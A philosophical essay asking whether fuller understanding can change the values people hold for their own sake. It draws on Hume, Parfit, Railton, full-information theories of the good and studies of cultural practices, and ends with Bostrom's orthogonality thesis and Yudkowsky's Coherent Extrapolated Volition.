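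Brandt learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. Hopi adults saw little wrong with this, though many white Americans would have been horrified. Brandt looked for factual beliefs that could explain the difference, as Duncker's view might suggest, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none, and cautiously concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic attitudes to animal suffering.

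This is a better test than most, because Brandt knew which beliefs would have explained the difference and looked for them. But the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1997 that it is very difficult for outsiders to be sure they understand everything an act means to the people who do it. Brandt might have missed something, just as the pacifist in Sen's argument might not have thought of every case.

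The difference may also not have been as deep as it looked. In the 1950s, many white Americans shot birds for sport or boiled live lobsters, and they too believed that animals feel pain. If asked, they might have said that hunting is different. Perhaps both groups cared somewhat about animals but had grown used to different kinds of cruelty. That would not support Duncker either, because the groups would differ in what they were used to, not in their factual beliefs.

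### Female genital cutting

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky gives the cutting of girls' genitals as an example of a moral dispute that is not really about facts. In parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia, people cut away some or all of a girl's external genitals for no medical reason. In the most severe form, infibulation, they also narrow the opening of the vagina. The practice can cause bleeding, infection and dangerous complications in childbirth.

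The political scientist Gerry Mackie gave a different account in 1996, comparing infibulation with footbinding in China. He argued that both practices persisted because parents believed their daughters could not marry well otherwise. A mother might wish nobody did it and still have it done to her daughter, because stopping alone would ruin the girl's chances of marrying well. Both this mother and a foreign doctor who is appalled by what she does want the girl to have a good life.

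Mackie's account differs from the experiments on inequality and immigration in that the mother's belief may be true. As long as other families insist on cut brides, telling her about infections will not solve her problem. She needs a reason to expect other families to change too. In China, reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie reports that in one rural district, 99% of the girls born around 1889 had their feet bound and none of those born around 1919 did, though parents there probably loved their daughters throughout.

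Mackie also describes beliefs that people are afraid to test. Some people in Nigeria believed that a baby would die if its head touched the mother's clitoris during birth. A woman who believes this will not leave her daughter uncut to test it, so she never discovers her mistake.

Marriage can't be the whole explanation. In 2015 Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues published a study of communities in Sudan, where they found that the share of families cutting their daughters ranged from nearly none to nearly all, with every proportion in between. If families did it mainly because other families do, nearly everyone in a community would do it or nearly everyone would have stopped. Neighboring families were making different choices, so they must have had other reasons too.

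The same researchers, Vogt and colleagues, then used these local disagreements in an experiment published in 2016. They made four films in Sudan about a family. In three of them, the relatives argue over whether to go on cutting their girls. One version focuses on the girls' marriage prospects, another on values such as health and purity, and the third on both. The fourth film doesn't mention cutting.

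Afterwards, the researchers used a computer test to measure how readily viewers associated uncut girls with good or bad things. Viewers of all three films about cutting had more favourable attitudes to uncut girls than viewers of the fourth film, and the combined film had the most lasting effect. The characters were all Sudanese, so viewers could change their minds without feeling that they were giving in to foreigners.

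This suggests that at least some people's attitudes to cutting can change without their first adopting different basic values. But viewers of the film may have learned about the health risks, realised that other Sudanese people had doubts, or simply sympathised with a girl on the screen, so the change may not have come from new facts. The researchers also measured attitudes rather than whether families stopped cutting their daughters.

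Some supporters of the practice don't fit Mackie's account. Fuambai Ahmadu, an anthropologist who grew up partly in the United States, chose to undergo the procedure as an adult among her family's people in Sierra Leone, and has defended it in her writing. She describes it as part of an initiation into a women's society that gives its members standing and authority. She did not mistakenly believe that she needed it to find a husband. Her disagreement with opponents is partly factual, because she thinks they exaggerate the harm to women's health and sexual pleasure.

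Suppose she and a critic came to agree about all the medical evidence. The critic might still say that nobody should do this to a child too young to consent, and a defender might reply that parents make many irreversible decisions for their children to bring them up as members of a community. If neither would change their mind whatever else they learned, Yudkowsky would be right about the two of them, though he could still be wrong about the mother who has her daughter cut because she fears that nobody will marry the girl otherwise.

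## Can better understanding change a value held for its own sake?

David Hume thought that facts could correct our wants only by correcting the beliefs behind them. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he says that a passion, by which he means any desire or emotion, can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on the belief that something exists when it doesn't, or it may lead us to choose a means that won't work. If a passion involves neither mistake, it doesn't go against reason, even if it makes a man prefer to see the whole world end than have his finger scratched.

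Hume's limit still lets learning change some terminal values. He gives resentment as an example: when someone injures him, he often wants the man to suffer, apart from any benefit to himself. Suppose Walter hates his neighbour because he thinks the neighbour poisoned his dog. He would be glad to see the man ruined even if he gained nothing by it. Then the vet finds that the dog drank antifreeze in Walter's garage. Learning this is enough to make Walter stop wanting the neighbour's ruin, which had been a terminal value for him.

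But Hume thinks that if Walter had hated his neighbour without believing anything false about him, no fact could have shown the hatred to be a mistake. He also warns that we often mistake calm passions, such as kindness or the love of life, for reason, because we hardly feel them. So when someone claims that thinking changed what she values for its own sake, a follower of Hume will suspect that she always cared about something deeper and only learned how to serve it. This is often true, but it explains very little if we assume a deeper value whenever we need one. We should therefore ask what the deeper value is and whether she would accept another way of serving it.

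### Deciding what an end is

Aristotle says that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, because we deliberate only about what contributes to our ends. Aurel Kolnai disputed this in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). David Wiggins argued in 1975 that Aristotle's words can cover more than choosing means, since what contributes to an end can include whatever would count as achieving it. People often know roughly what they want but have trouble deciding what would satisfy them.

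Suppose Ruth wants her son Leo to have a good education. She would want this even if he were going to inherit a fortune, but she couldn't say exactly what a good education is. She starts by judging schools on their exam results and visits the one with the best. A boy there with excellent marks in history recites five causes of the First World War. When she asks which he finds most convincing, he says that won't be in the exam. Ruth thinks he hasn't learned much history.

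At the next school, the children argue cheerfully about everything, but several can't do long division. She doesn't like that either, because a child who can't check a sum has to take other people's word for it. After a month of this, she decides that a good education would leave Leo able and keen to find things out for himself. Carpentry, which she had thought of as a hobby, might now be part of that education.

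Some of Ruth's thinking was about means, such as which school teaches arithmetic best. But she already knew what the first school had done for the boy and still had to decide whether she wanted that for Leo.

Henry Richardson calls this "specifying" an end and describes it in detail in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A person replaces a vague end with a more definite one, so that achieving the definite end is a way of achieving the vague one. If Ruth had decided that Leo should leave school and earn money, she would have been giving up her end, not specifying it. Richardson thinks we should choose between specifications by how well they fit our other commitments. Ruth also hopes that Leo will grow up able to disagree with her, and an education in finding things out fits that hope well.

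A follower of Hume might say that Ruth only ever wanted Leo to be happy, and has now learned what sort of school makes children happy. We can ask whether she would be content with the first school if its pupils grew up just as happy. Some parents would be, and for them education is a means to happiness. If Ruth wouldn't, her deeper value must be something other than Leo's happiness.

A more convincing explanation is that Ruth relied on her feelings throughout, since the boy's answer dismayed her. Another parent, Daniel, might admire the boy for knowing what the exam required, and decide that a good education means discipline and sound qualifications. Both parents could have their facts right, so Hume's limit still holds. But Ruth had always pictured curiosity and good marks together, so she wasn't applying an existing preference for curiosity over marks.

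Whether her terminal value has changed depends on how we describe it. She still wants a good education for Leo, but a month ago she would have been delighted with a place at the first school, and now she would turn it down.

Hempel thought we could always reconsider our basic value judgments. In *Science and Human Values*, he compares them to scientific observations. Scientists must accept some observations without further tests to test a theory at all, but they can reject an observation later. If someone reports that furniture floated at a séance, physicists will doubt the report before they doubt their physics.

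The comparison is useful but leaves out a difficulty. When a report conflicts with a well-tested theory, scientists have some reason to think the report is false. If Ruth finds that curiosity and high marks conflict, she learns that she can't have as much of both as she hoped, but she still has to decide which to give up.

### Learning to love music

Ruth at least had a rough idea of what she wanted. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire a value they hardly understand, such as a student in a music appreciation class. Suppose Priya takes such a class because she wants to love classical music, although it currently puts her to sleep. She gets through each symphony by promising herself chocolate at the end.

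If a friend asks Priya why she bothers, she has no very good answer. She would like a high mark, but she could get that more easily in another class. She could say that the music is beautiful, but so far she has only other people's word for it. Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic", because they anticipate a value that the person doesn't yet fully grasp. Priya knows her reason is inadequate and hopes to have a better one by the end of the course. She wants to appreciate music in particular, whereas the retired man who took up gardening to have something to care about would have been just as happy with chess.

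Priya may have enrolled because she wanted to be a cultured person. Some students want this, and they stop listening once they know enough to discuss music at a dinner party. Or she may have wanted pleasure and believed friends who said she was missing some. But two years later she listens to a Schubert quintet alone at night, and would be sorry if nobody ever played it again. None of her earlier values included this concern. Hume could agree, since he doesn't claim that people keep the same passions all their lives, only that reason alone cannot move them.

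Priya may have come to love the quintet partly because she heard it so often. But she also learned to notice when a tune from the opening comes back in a different key. That return is part of what she loves, and she couldn't have loved it before she could hear it. To that extent, better understanding gave her a new terminal value. Understanding the music doesn't guarantee loving it, though, since the student beside her may hear the tune come back just as clearly and feel nothing.

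People can also work their way towards values that aren't worth having. A recruit to a cult may sit through dull lectures because older members promise that he will understand in time, and two years later he may be sure that he does. His progress could feel to him exactly as Priya's feels to her. Since we can't rely on the feeling of having understood, we have to ask what the person has learned. Priya can show what she has learned by playing the two passages to someone who doubts her, but the recruit may have nothing to show except his devotion.

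### Becoming a parent

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach us things we could not have learned beforehand. Someone who has never eaten a durian, a pungent fruit, can't learn what it tastes like from a description. In Paul's view, people also can't know what having a first child is like until they have one, and the experience may change what they care about most.

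This creates a problem for decision theory. To calculate the expected utility of having a child, a man needs to know how good or bad fatherhood would be for him. Paul argues that a man who can't know what fatherhood is like can't assign those utilities in the usual way. Other fathers can tell him that they are happy, but he may not respond as they did. He may also end up judging his new life by values he doesn't have yet. Paul suggests that he could instead ask whether he wants to discover what that life would be like.

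The durian example is consistent with Hume's view. Hume says he may want a fruit because he expects it to taste delicious, and that he stops wanting it when someone convinces him it doesn't. Tasting the durian corrects the same kind of belief without changing which tastes the person likes.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a harder case, in which a man decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, although he may not even like children. Bostrom suggests that deeper values could explain the decision. The man may want to become someone who cares about another person for that person's sake, or he may want experiences that only a parent can have.

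These values might explain why he chose to become a father, but they don't show that he already valued the child. Hume offers a better explanation. He lists kindness to children among the instincts nature has given us, which would mean that the man had the instinct all along and the baby only awakened it. That may well be what caused the change, but an instinct someone has never felt is not yet something he values. Otherwise, we would have to say that a five-year-old boy already values romantic love. So the father's terminal values do change, even if human nature made the change easy to predict.

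It is less clear that the father changed because he understood something. Weeks of holding a baby might make a man love her without teaching him much. A drug might make someone care only about dancing, and he too might insist that nobody can understand until they have tried it. The father has learned how much his daughter depends on him and that she laughs when he sneezes. Knowing these things may be part of why he loves her, but another man could learn the same things about his daughter without coming to love her.

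Changes like these are compatible with the "orthogonality thesis" in Bostrom's paper on artificial intelligence. The thesis is that almost any final goal, meaning a terminal value, could in principle be combined with almost any level of intelligence. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could care only about calculating the digits of pi, and it might learn everything there is to know about Schubert or babies without coming to care about either. If Bostrom is right, knowledge and skill do not force every possible mind to adopt particular values. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and human minds may still be such that people grow attached to what they come to know well. Bostrom also says that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps often because they don't know exactly what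 those goals are.

### Parfit's glass tunnel

Learning can also undermine a value by showing that its object doesn't exist. Most people care about their own survival in a special way, and many would care about it even if it served no other purpose. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that this concern usually involves a mistake. He thinks that whether some future person will be me consists only in how his body, memories and character are connected with mine, whereas we tend to believe it is a deep further fact.

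Derek Parfit imagines a machine that destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars, with all his memories and his whole character. He might be afraid to use it, because the man on Mars might not be him. But if he is worried about losing some deep fact that makes him the same person over time, beyond the continuity of his body and mind, an ordinary journey by spaceship wouldn't preserve it either, because he thinks there is no such fact.

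Parfit says that accepting this changed how he felt. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel that he was moving through faster every year, with darkness at the end. Then the walls disappeared. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's, and his death seemed less bad to him.

Hume can easily accept this change, since Parfit's concern had rested partly on something that doesn't exist. We don't need a deeper value to explain why his concern weakened. A deeper value might explain why he came to care more about others, if he had always cared about them and his worries about himself had got in the way.

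However, the discovery didn't settle what Parfit should value instead. Someone who stops believing in the deep fact may accept the Extreme Claim, that he has no reason to be specially concerned about his own future, or the Moderate Claim, that the psychological connections give him a reason for this concern. Parfit thinks both claims are defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either. He had once compared the deep fact to the sun and the connections to the moon, which may dominate the sky after sunset, but he accepts that an opponent could reject this comparison because night is not day. He also allows that a person may care a little about keeping his present body, as people do about keeping their own wedding rings.

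His feelings also changed less than the image of the tunnel suggests. He says he would still be greatly distressed to learn he would later be in severe pain. By thinking hard about his arguments, he could suppress his concern for his future, but only briefly. He compares his remaining doubts with the fear he feels when he looks down from the top of a skyscraper and knows he is safe. A person can feel that fear without being mistaken about the danger, contrary to Hume's claim that our passions yield the moment we see that a supposition is false.

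Parfit's views about time had even less effect. In *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he was inclined to think that the passage of time is a myth, and that this supports caring equally about past and future experiences. But *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* (Wilkinson, 2023) notes that Parfit had earlier admitted to being fairly indifferent to his own past suffering, like everyone else.

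### Do people who deny the self fear death less?

Buddhist philosophers argued long before Parfit that we fear death because we wrongly believe in a lasting self. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested whether people who reject that belief fear death less. They compared Tibetan Buddhists from monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans.

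The monastics firmly rejected a lasting self. Every one of them rated how similar they would be in five years to their present selves as 0, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Ninety-five percent said they coped with the thought of death by reminding themselves that no self stays the same.

The researchers then gave 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, a questionnaire about what frightened them about the prospect of dying within a year. Four of its items were about losing the self. In a separate task, people imagined they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger, and the researchers varied how much longer it would let the stranger live, from a month or less to more than five years.

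| Group | Belief in a lasting core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Hindus in India | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | not tested |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 2.99 | 3.63 | not tested |
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
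| How a good Buddhist should answer, according to 30 scholars | 1.53 | 2.23 | not tested |

Nichols and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The monastics feared death more than any other group only on the items about losing the self, though Nichols and colleagues write in their abstract as if this were true of fear of death overall. On the whole questionnaire, which also covered worries such as the effect on family and punishment after death, the monastics scored about the same as most other groups.

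These results don't show that denying the self makes people more afraid. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese also tended to deny the self, and they feared losing it about as much as the Americans did. Monastics differ from the other groups in many ways besides their beliefs. Wilkinson suggests, for example, that regular meditation on death might make them more anxious about it. He also suggests that people may mainly fear losing the next few days or weeks, to which they are closely connected even on Parfit's view.

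Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics accept the doctrine without having fully absorbed it. When a person remembers a first kiss, it seems to her that she was the one who had it, whatever she believes about the self. Buddhists distinguish a belief in the self that comes from philosophy or religion, which argument can remove, from an innate sense of self, which they think only long meditation can remove. None of the people in the study were long-term meditators.

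A follower of Hume could therefore say that the monastics are still afraid because, at some level, they still believe. That may be right, but if we treat the fear as proof of the belief, nothing could count against Hume's claim that passions yield once we see our mistake. We would need some other sign that the belief had survived, and the vividness of people's memories is at best an indirect one. The study is still good evidence that a person can sincerely accept an argument, and even rely on it for comfort, without it changing her fears as expected.

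Studies of experienced meditators are more encouraging, but they are hard to interpret. Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 of them for *Advanced Meditators' Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life* (2026). About 29% saw death as a natural event to accept without fear or attachment. But the most common view, held by 40%, was that consciousness survives death, which is a different reason for being calm. *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* describes signs in meditators' brains that the researchers interpret as acceptance of death, but someone could show such signs and still care just as much about staying alive.

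Fear may also have a purpose in Tibetan practice. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study, describes monastics and laypeople who use the thought of death to fight desire and attachment. So some of the frightened monastics may be partway through their training rather than failing at it.

Other Buddhists may not think the doctrine should change what they feel for the people they love. Wilkinson retells a story about Satsujo, an eighteenth-century disciple of the Zen master Hakuin, who wept bitterly when her granddaughter died. An old neighbour told her people would wonder why an enlightened woman was making so much noise. She called him a fool and said her tears were better for the girl than incense, flowers and lamps. Perhaps her love had never depended on believing that the girl had a lasting self, so giving up that belief gave her no reason to love her granddaughter less.

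## What would a person value with full information?

If people's values can improve as they learn more, perhaps the values that count are the ones they would have if they knew everything relevant. Philosophers have turned this idea into full-information accounts of what is good for a person. On these accounts, something is good for a person who would want it, or want it for themselves, if they knew all the relevant facts.

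In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb explains part of the appeal of these theories. If a person's good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be hard to see why she should care about it. A full-information account ties her good to her own wants but also allows that she may want the wrong things because she doesn't know enough.

### From Sidgwick to Brandt

Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of this idea in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). People often get what they want and are disappointed, so he suggested that a person's good is what they would want now if they foresaw all the consequences of everything they could do and imagined them properly. But this makes a person's good just a fact about their psychology. Sidgwick thought it left out part of the common-sense view, which is that people also have reason to pursue their good.

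John Rawls developed the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts the odd consequence that counting grass is what is good for this man if he would still choose that life after thinking carefully about the facts.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at times when they could affect what he wants. Nobody praises him, scolds him or tells him what is good. According to *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988), the person may use only facts that are accepted by the science of his day or supported by publicly available evidence. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this procedure.

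Suppose Martin's parents sneered at tradesmen. He likes fixing pipes and hates his office job, but the thought of being a plumber makes him cringe. If he repeatedly pictured what plumbers do, what they earn and how their customers treat them, his aversion might fade. If it did, it was irrational on Brandt's account, even though it never rested on a false belief about plumbing.

The philosopher Adrian Piper objects in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that this test separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. Repetition may gradually remove Martin's aversion, as it can remove a fear of spiders, without his reasoning about anything. The test also counts a woman's wish to avoid house spiders as rational if she knows they are harmless but no amount of picturing this makes her less afraid. Brandt accepted results like this, but they make it less clear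 why surviving the treatment should count in a desire's favour.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the best-known version of the theory. In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves a tall glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Drinking plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better and even help with the homesickness.

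Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his body, mind, history and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. He would want himself to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

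Lonnie-Plus's situation is too different from Lonnie's for us to simply ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Railton points out that Lonnie-Plus doesn't want more information, because he already has all of it, whereas Lonnie could use some. Michael Smith later borrowed an example from Gary Watson. A man has just lost badly at squash and is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual man to leave the court.

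Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts Lonnie-Plus would go by, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wishes. These facts include the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes, the new tastes he could acquire and what each drink would do to him. Railton compares this with the chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. A perfectly informed physicist would put the chance at one in five because it is one in five, not the other way round.

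These facts can also explain what happens to people. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. The difference is that Tad's wants matched his interests, whether by luck or because he knew how to treat dehydration.

However, Lonnie is wrong only about means, since he wanted to feel better all along. Railton defines an intrinsic good for a person as something in his interest apart from any other interest of his, but the example doesn't show how full information would reveal one. Railton also admits that some people may turn out to have an interest in things the rest of us find repulsive. He would say that these things are morally or aesthetically bad, but still good for those people.

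### Would everyone agree?

Railton expects people's interests to differ where the people differ. Smith makes a bolder claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. His claim is about what people have reason to do rather than only what is good for them. He thinks a woman has reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, meaning that she had no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and a coherent, unified set of desires.

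Smith argues from the way people talk about reasons. If one woman says there is reason to help a stranger and another denies it, they seem to disagree. They would not seem to if each meant only "reason for someone with my desires". They also argue as if they expected good arguments to persuade anyone. Smith adds that arguments have helped settle some bitter moral disputes, such as the one over slavery. He accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about.

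The history gives Smith only a little support. People who gave up defending slavery had held false beliefs, but many had also stopped profiting from it. We also don't know how a dispute like Brandt's over the Hopi and their birds would end if both sides knew everything. Making desires coherent doesn't obviously help either. Rawls's grass-counter could have very coherent desires, and so could a man who cares only about himself. Smith can reply that the selfish man would notice that his desires fit badly with other people's reasons. But the man would have to care about that already, or Smith would have to show that reason alone could make him care.

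### When knowing more makes things worse

Learning can put people off things that are good for them. Allan Gibbard raised this problem in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). If a man vividly pictured what was going on in the intestines of everyone at the table, he might lose all desire to eat in company. He would have the facts right and would in one way understand the dinner better than before, but it would be absurd to conclude that dining with friends was never good for him.

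This case is another reason to ask, as Railton does, what the informed self would want for the actual self. The man who can't stop seeing intestines may be too disgusted to eat, but he can still want his actual self to go out and enjoy the evening.

Asking what a fully informed Lonnie would want for his ordinary self works only if the informed Lonnie remains a sympathetic adviser. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), suggests that the informed Lonnie might see his ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage. Someone who can follow every argument and hear every note in a symphony might rather die than go back to being the ordinary Lonnie. We could require the informed Lonnie to care about his ordinary self and make allowances for him, but then he would need some idea of what is good for his ordinary self before he could tell us.

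### The child and the piano

Velleman argues against Brandt that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how he represents them. He can take in a fact as a sentence, a picture, a number or a story. None of these is the only accurate way to represent it, and each may leave him wanting something different.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes a man called Denny who is about to buy a grand piano. Denny knows that giving the $10,000 to a malaria charity instead would probably save several lives, and he would give it away if he imagined those lives more vividly. Most of us will think this would be an improvement. But Denny could also imagine the piano more vividly, including the sound of the first chord and his daughter learning to play. A film about a feverish child, a table of death rates and a recording of a Chopin nocturne might all give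 him accurate information, but they would affect his choice differently.

Brandt could say that Denny should see all of them. But he would have to see them in some order and for some length of time, and the facts don't determine either. It may be better to count only the desires that would survive every accurate presentation. Lonnie's preference for clear fluids would probably pass, since a leaflet, a diagram and a doctor's warning would all have the same effect on him. Denny might be left without an answer. The theory was supposed to provide one, but there may be no fact about what he would want with full information.

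### Every life from the inside

To rank all the lives a woman could lead, her informed self has to know what each would be like for her. If that, like the taste of durian in Paul's example, can't be learned from a description, the informed self would have to live each life or do something equivalent.

Sobel argues that nobody could properly judge all their possible lives with full information. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community is not knowing any other way of life. Someone who has already been a banker and a trapeze artist can't find out what that is like by moving to an Amish farm. Even if she forgot each life before starting the next and remembered them all at the end, she would then have to hold thousands of lives in mind at once, and she would remember the farm while knowing the alternatives. It is far from clear that her verdict would be fair to a woman who had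 never left.

Connie Rosati argues similarly in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that what a person can appreciate depends on her character. A timid woman and a reckless one see the same mountain differently, and no single character could see it both ways. So the adviser must either miss some of what the lives have to offer or change so much that it is unclear why the original woman should listen to her. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati also holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and a stranger's advice may not.

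Rosati adds that people have ideals that conflict with their present motives. An irritable father may want to be a patient man, but a theory that starts from his present motives might only give him better ways to act on his irritation. Beaulieu (1997) replies that the father's ideal is one of his motives, so the theory can take it into account. This is a good reply, and it reduces Rosati's problem to the familiar one of deciding how much the father's ideal matters compared with his other desires.

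We can also reply to Sobel and Rosati by giving up the complete ranking. A woman choosing between two jobs doesn't need to know what it would be like to be Amish. She could spend a week in each office and talk to the people who work there. This would tell her a good deal, but it is common sense and doesn't require an ideal adviser.

### Why listen to the informed self?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies going by the desires a person would have with full information rather than the ones she actually has. It makes sense to ask someone with a working watch for the time because there is a correct time and her answer depends on it. But if a person's desires are what make things good for her, there is no independent truth about her good for an informed self to detect.

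Sobel replied in 2009 that information lets a person respond to what an option is really like. If a man reaches for a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, that doesn't show he wants petrol. To find out whether he does, we have to tell him what is in the glass. This explains why a theory based on desires should correct mistakes about their objects. But it doesn't explain why his desires should count only after he has become calmer or more imaginative, as some versions of the theory require.

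Railton can answer differently. He thinks facts about Lonnie make clear fluids good for him, so Lonnie-Plus really is like a person with a good watch. But this leaves open why those facts, and not others, make something good for Lonnie. For clear fluids, we can point to his wish to feel better. That kind of explanation is harder to give for something he would value for itself.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, presses this point in the most recent criticism of Railton. David is miserable in a foreign city and wants to turn on the radio, which has nothing but dull news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. Suppose listening to music is good for him in itself. Zhuang asks how we could tell that a fully informed David would send him to the festival, and considers three answers:

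- If we can't tell, David's good seems to depend on unexplained personal desires, and the theory goes round in a circle.
- If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, so it isn't independent in the way Railton wants. This answer also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it.
- If we can tell because David would come to love music once he knew more about it, this gives him no reason to go tonight, when he would feel nothing.

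The first two answers are only minor problems for Railton's account. There can be a fact about what David would want even if nobody can discover it, just as uranium has a chance of decaying whether or not anyone has measured it. And Railton wants a person's good to be independent of what he thinks is good for him, but it can still depend on his tastes, which are among the facts Lonnie-Plus considers. The third answer is a more serious problem. Railton can say that an informed David would take account of David's present ear for music and, if David could learn to enjoy music, would want him to go to a beginners' class instead of a festival. But if David could equally well learn to love chess, boxing or prayer, full information about him may not determine which he should learn to love.

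### Clara and the pigs

The order in which a person learns things may also affect the values she ends up with. Clara, for example, eats meat and has never thought much about it. She is going to spend one week looking after pigs and another working in a slaughterhouse.

Suppose she looks after the pigs first. She finds that they know their names, have favourite companions and work out how to open the gate. By Friday she is fond of them. The slaughterhouse then horrifies her, and she ends up caring about the lives of pigs for their own sake.

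Now suppose she starts at the slaughterhouse. She feels sick on Monday, but by Friday she is used to the work. The following week she learns that pigs know their names and can open gates. She finds this interesting but still eats bacon.

Clara has learned the same facts about pigs by the end of both fortnights, and her final attitude doesn't rest on a false belief in either case, so this isn't a correction of the kind Hume allowed. In a footnote, Railton suggests that we can work out what a fully informed person would want by adding a little information at a time, but only if the order in which we add it makes no difference in the end, and he calls that a big "if".

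Full information would include the fact that the order mattered, so we could tell both Claras about it. The second might decide that the slaughterhouse had hardened her and made her miss something, or that a week of scratching pigs behind the ears would have made her sentimental. To say which Clara sees the pigs clearly, we need a view about how much pigs matter, and the procedure was supposed to supply that view.

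### An AI that acts on what people would want

Proposals for artificial intelligence have put this idea to practical use. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what we should want a very powerful AI to do. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

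Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where the answers converge and people's wishes agree. He prefers this to giving the AI a list of moral principles because its programmers may get the list wrong, and because people a few centuries ago were confident about principles that now appal us.

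Another example involving Fred shows why Yudkowsky includes people's wishes about their own desires. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not what Fred really wants.

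Yudkowsky anticipated several of the difficulties above and named three of them. "Spread" means that a person's improved wishes could turn out in many different ways, as Clara's could. "Muddle" means that those wishes contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. The greater any of these is, the less the AI should do, and it should be especially cautious about imposing something rather than preventing something. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

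He holds human beings to a stricter standard. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should let Fred decide, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to run their lives "for their own good".

This caution answers part of the worry about order, because the AI would leave a question open if people's wishes might go either way. But the AI still has to start with some procedure for working out what people would want. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. The hunter might come to share the scientist's curiosity if he learned enough. It would then be hard to say whether we had discovered what the hunter wanted or replaced him with a scientist. Yudkowsky answers that people's wishes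 should also determine how the AI works out their wishes, and that the first procedure only has to be good enough to find a better one.

### A brain the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith once leaned towards the view that a person should value whatever an ideal version of that person would value, and his essay explains why he came to doubt it. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which would take a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain their appeal, though he says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. The ordinary Joe would rather have a field of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake.

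Galaxy Joe may see something wonderful that Joe can't, or the process that produced him may just have given him values alien to Joe's. To decide, we need to know which ways of changing a person improve his values and which merely replace them. Carlsmith considers three ways to tell them apart.

We could pick the process without consulting Joe's attitudes, for example by requiring full information. But if facts alone can't determine what Joe should want for its own sake, full information can't either. He would still have to weigh his conflicting wants, and the facts don't settle whether he should do that in a calm mood or a passionate one.

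We could use the process Joe himself favours, but he may be torn between several or wrong about them. Some people would choose a process that locked in their present beliefs and kept them ignorant for ever.

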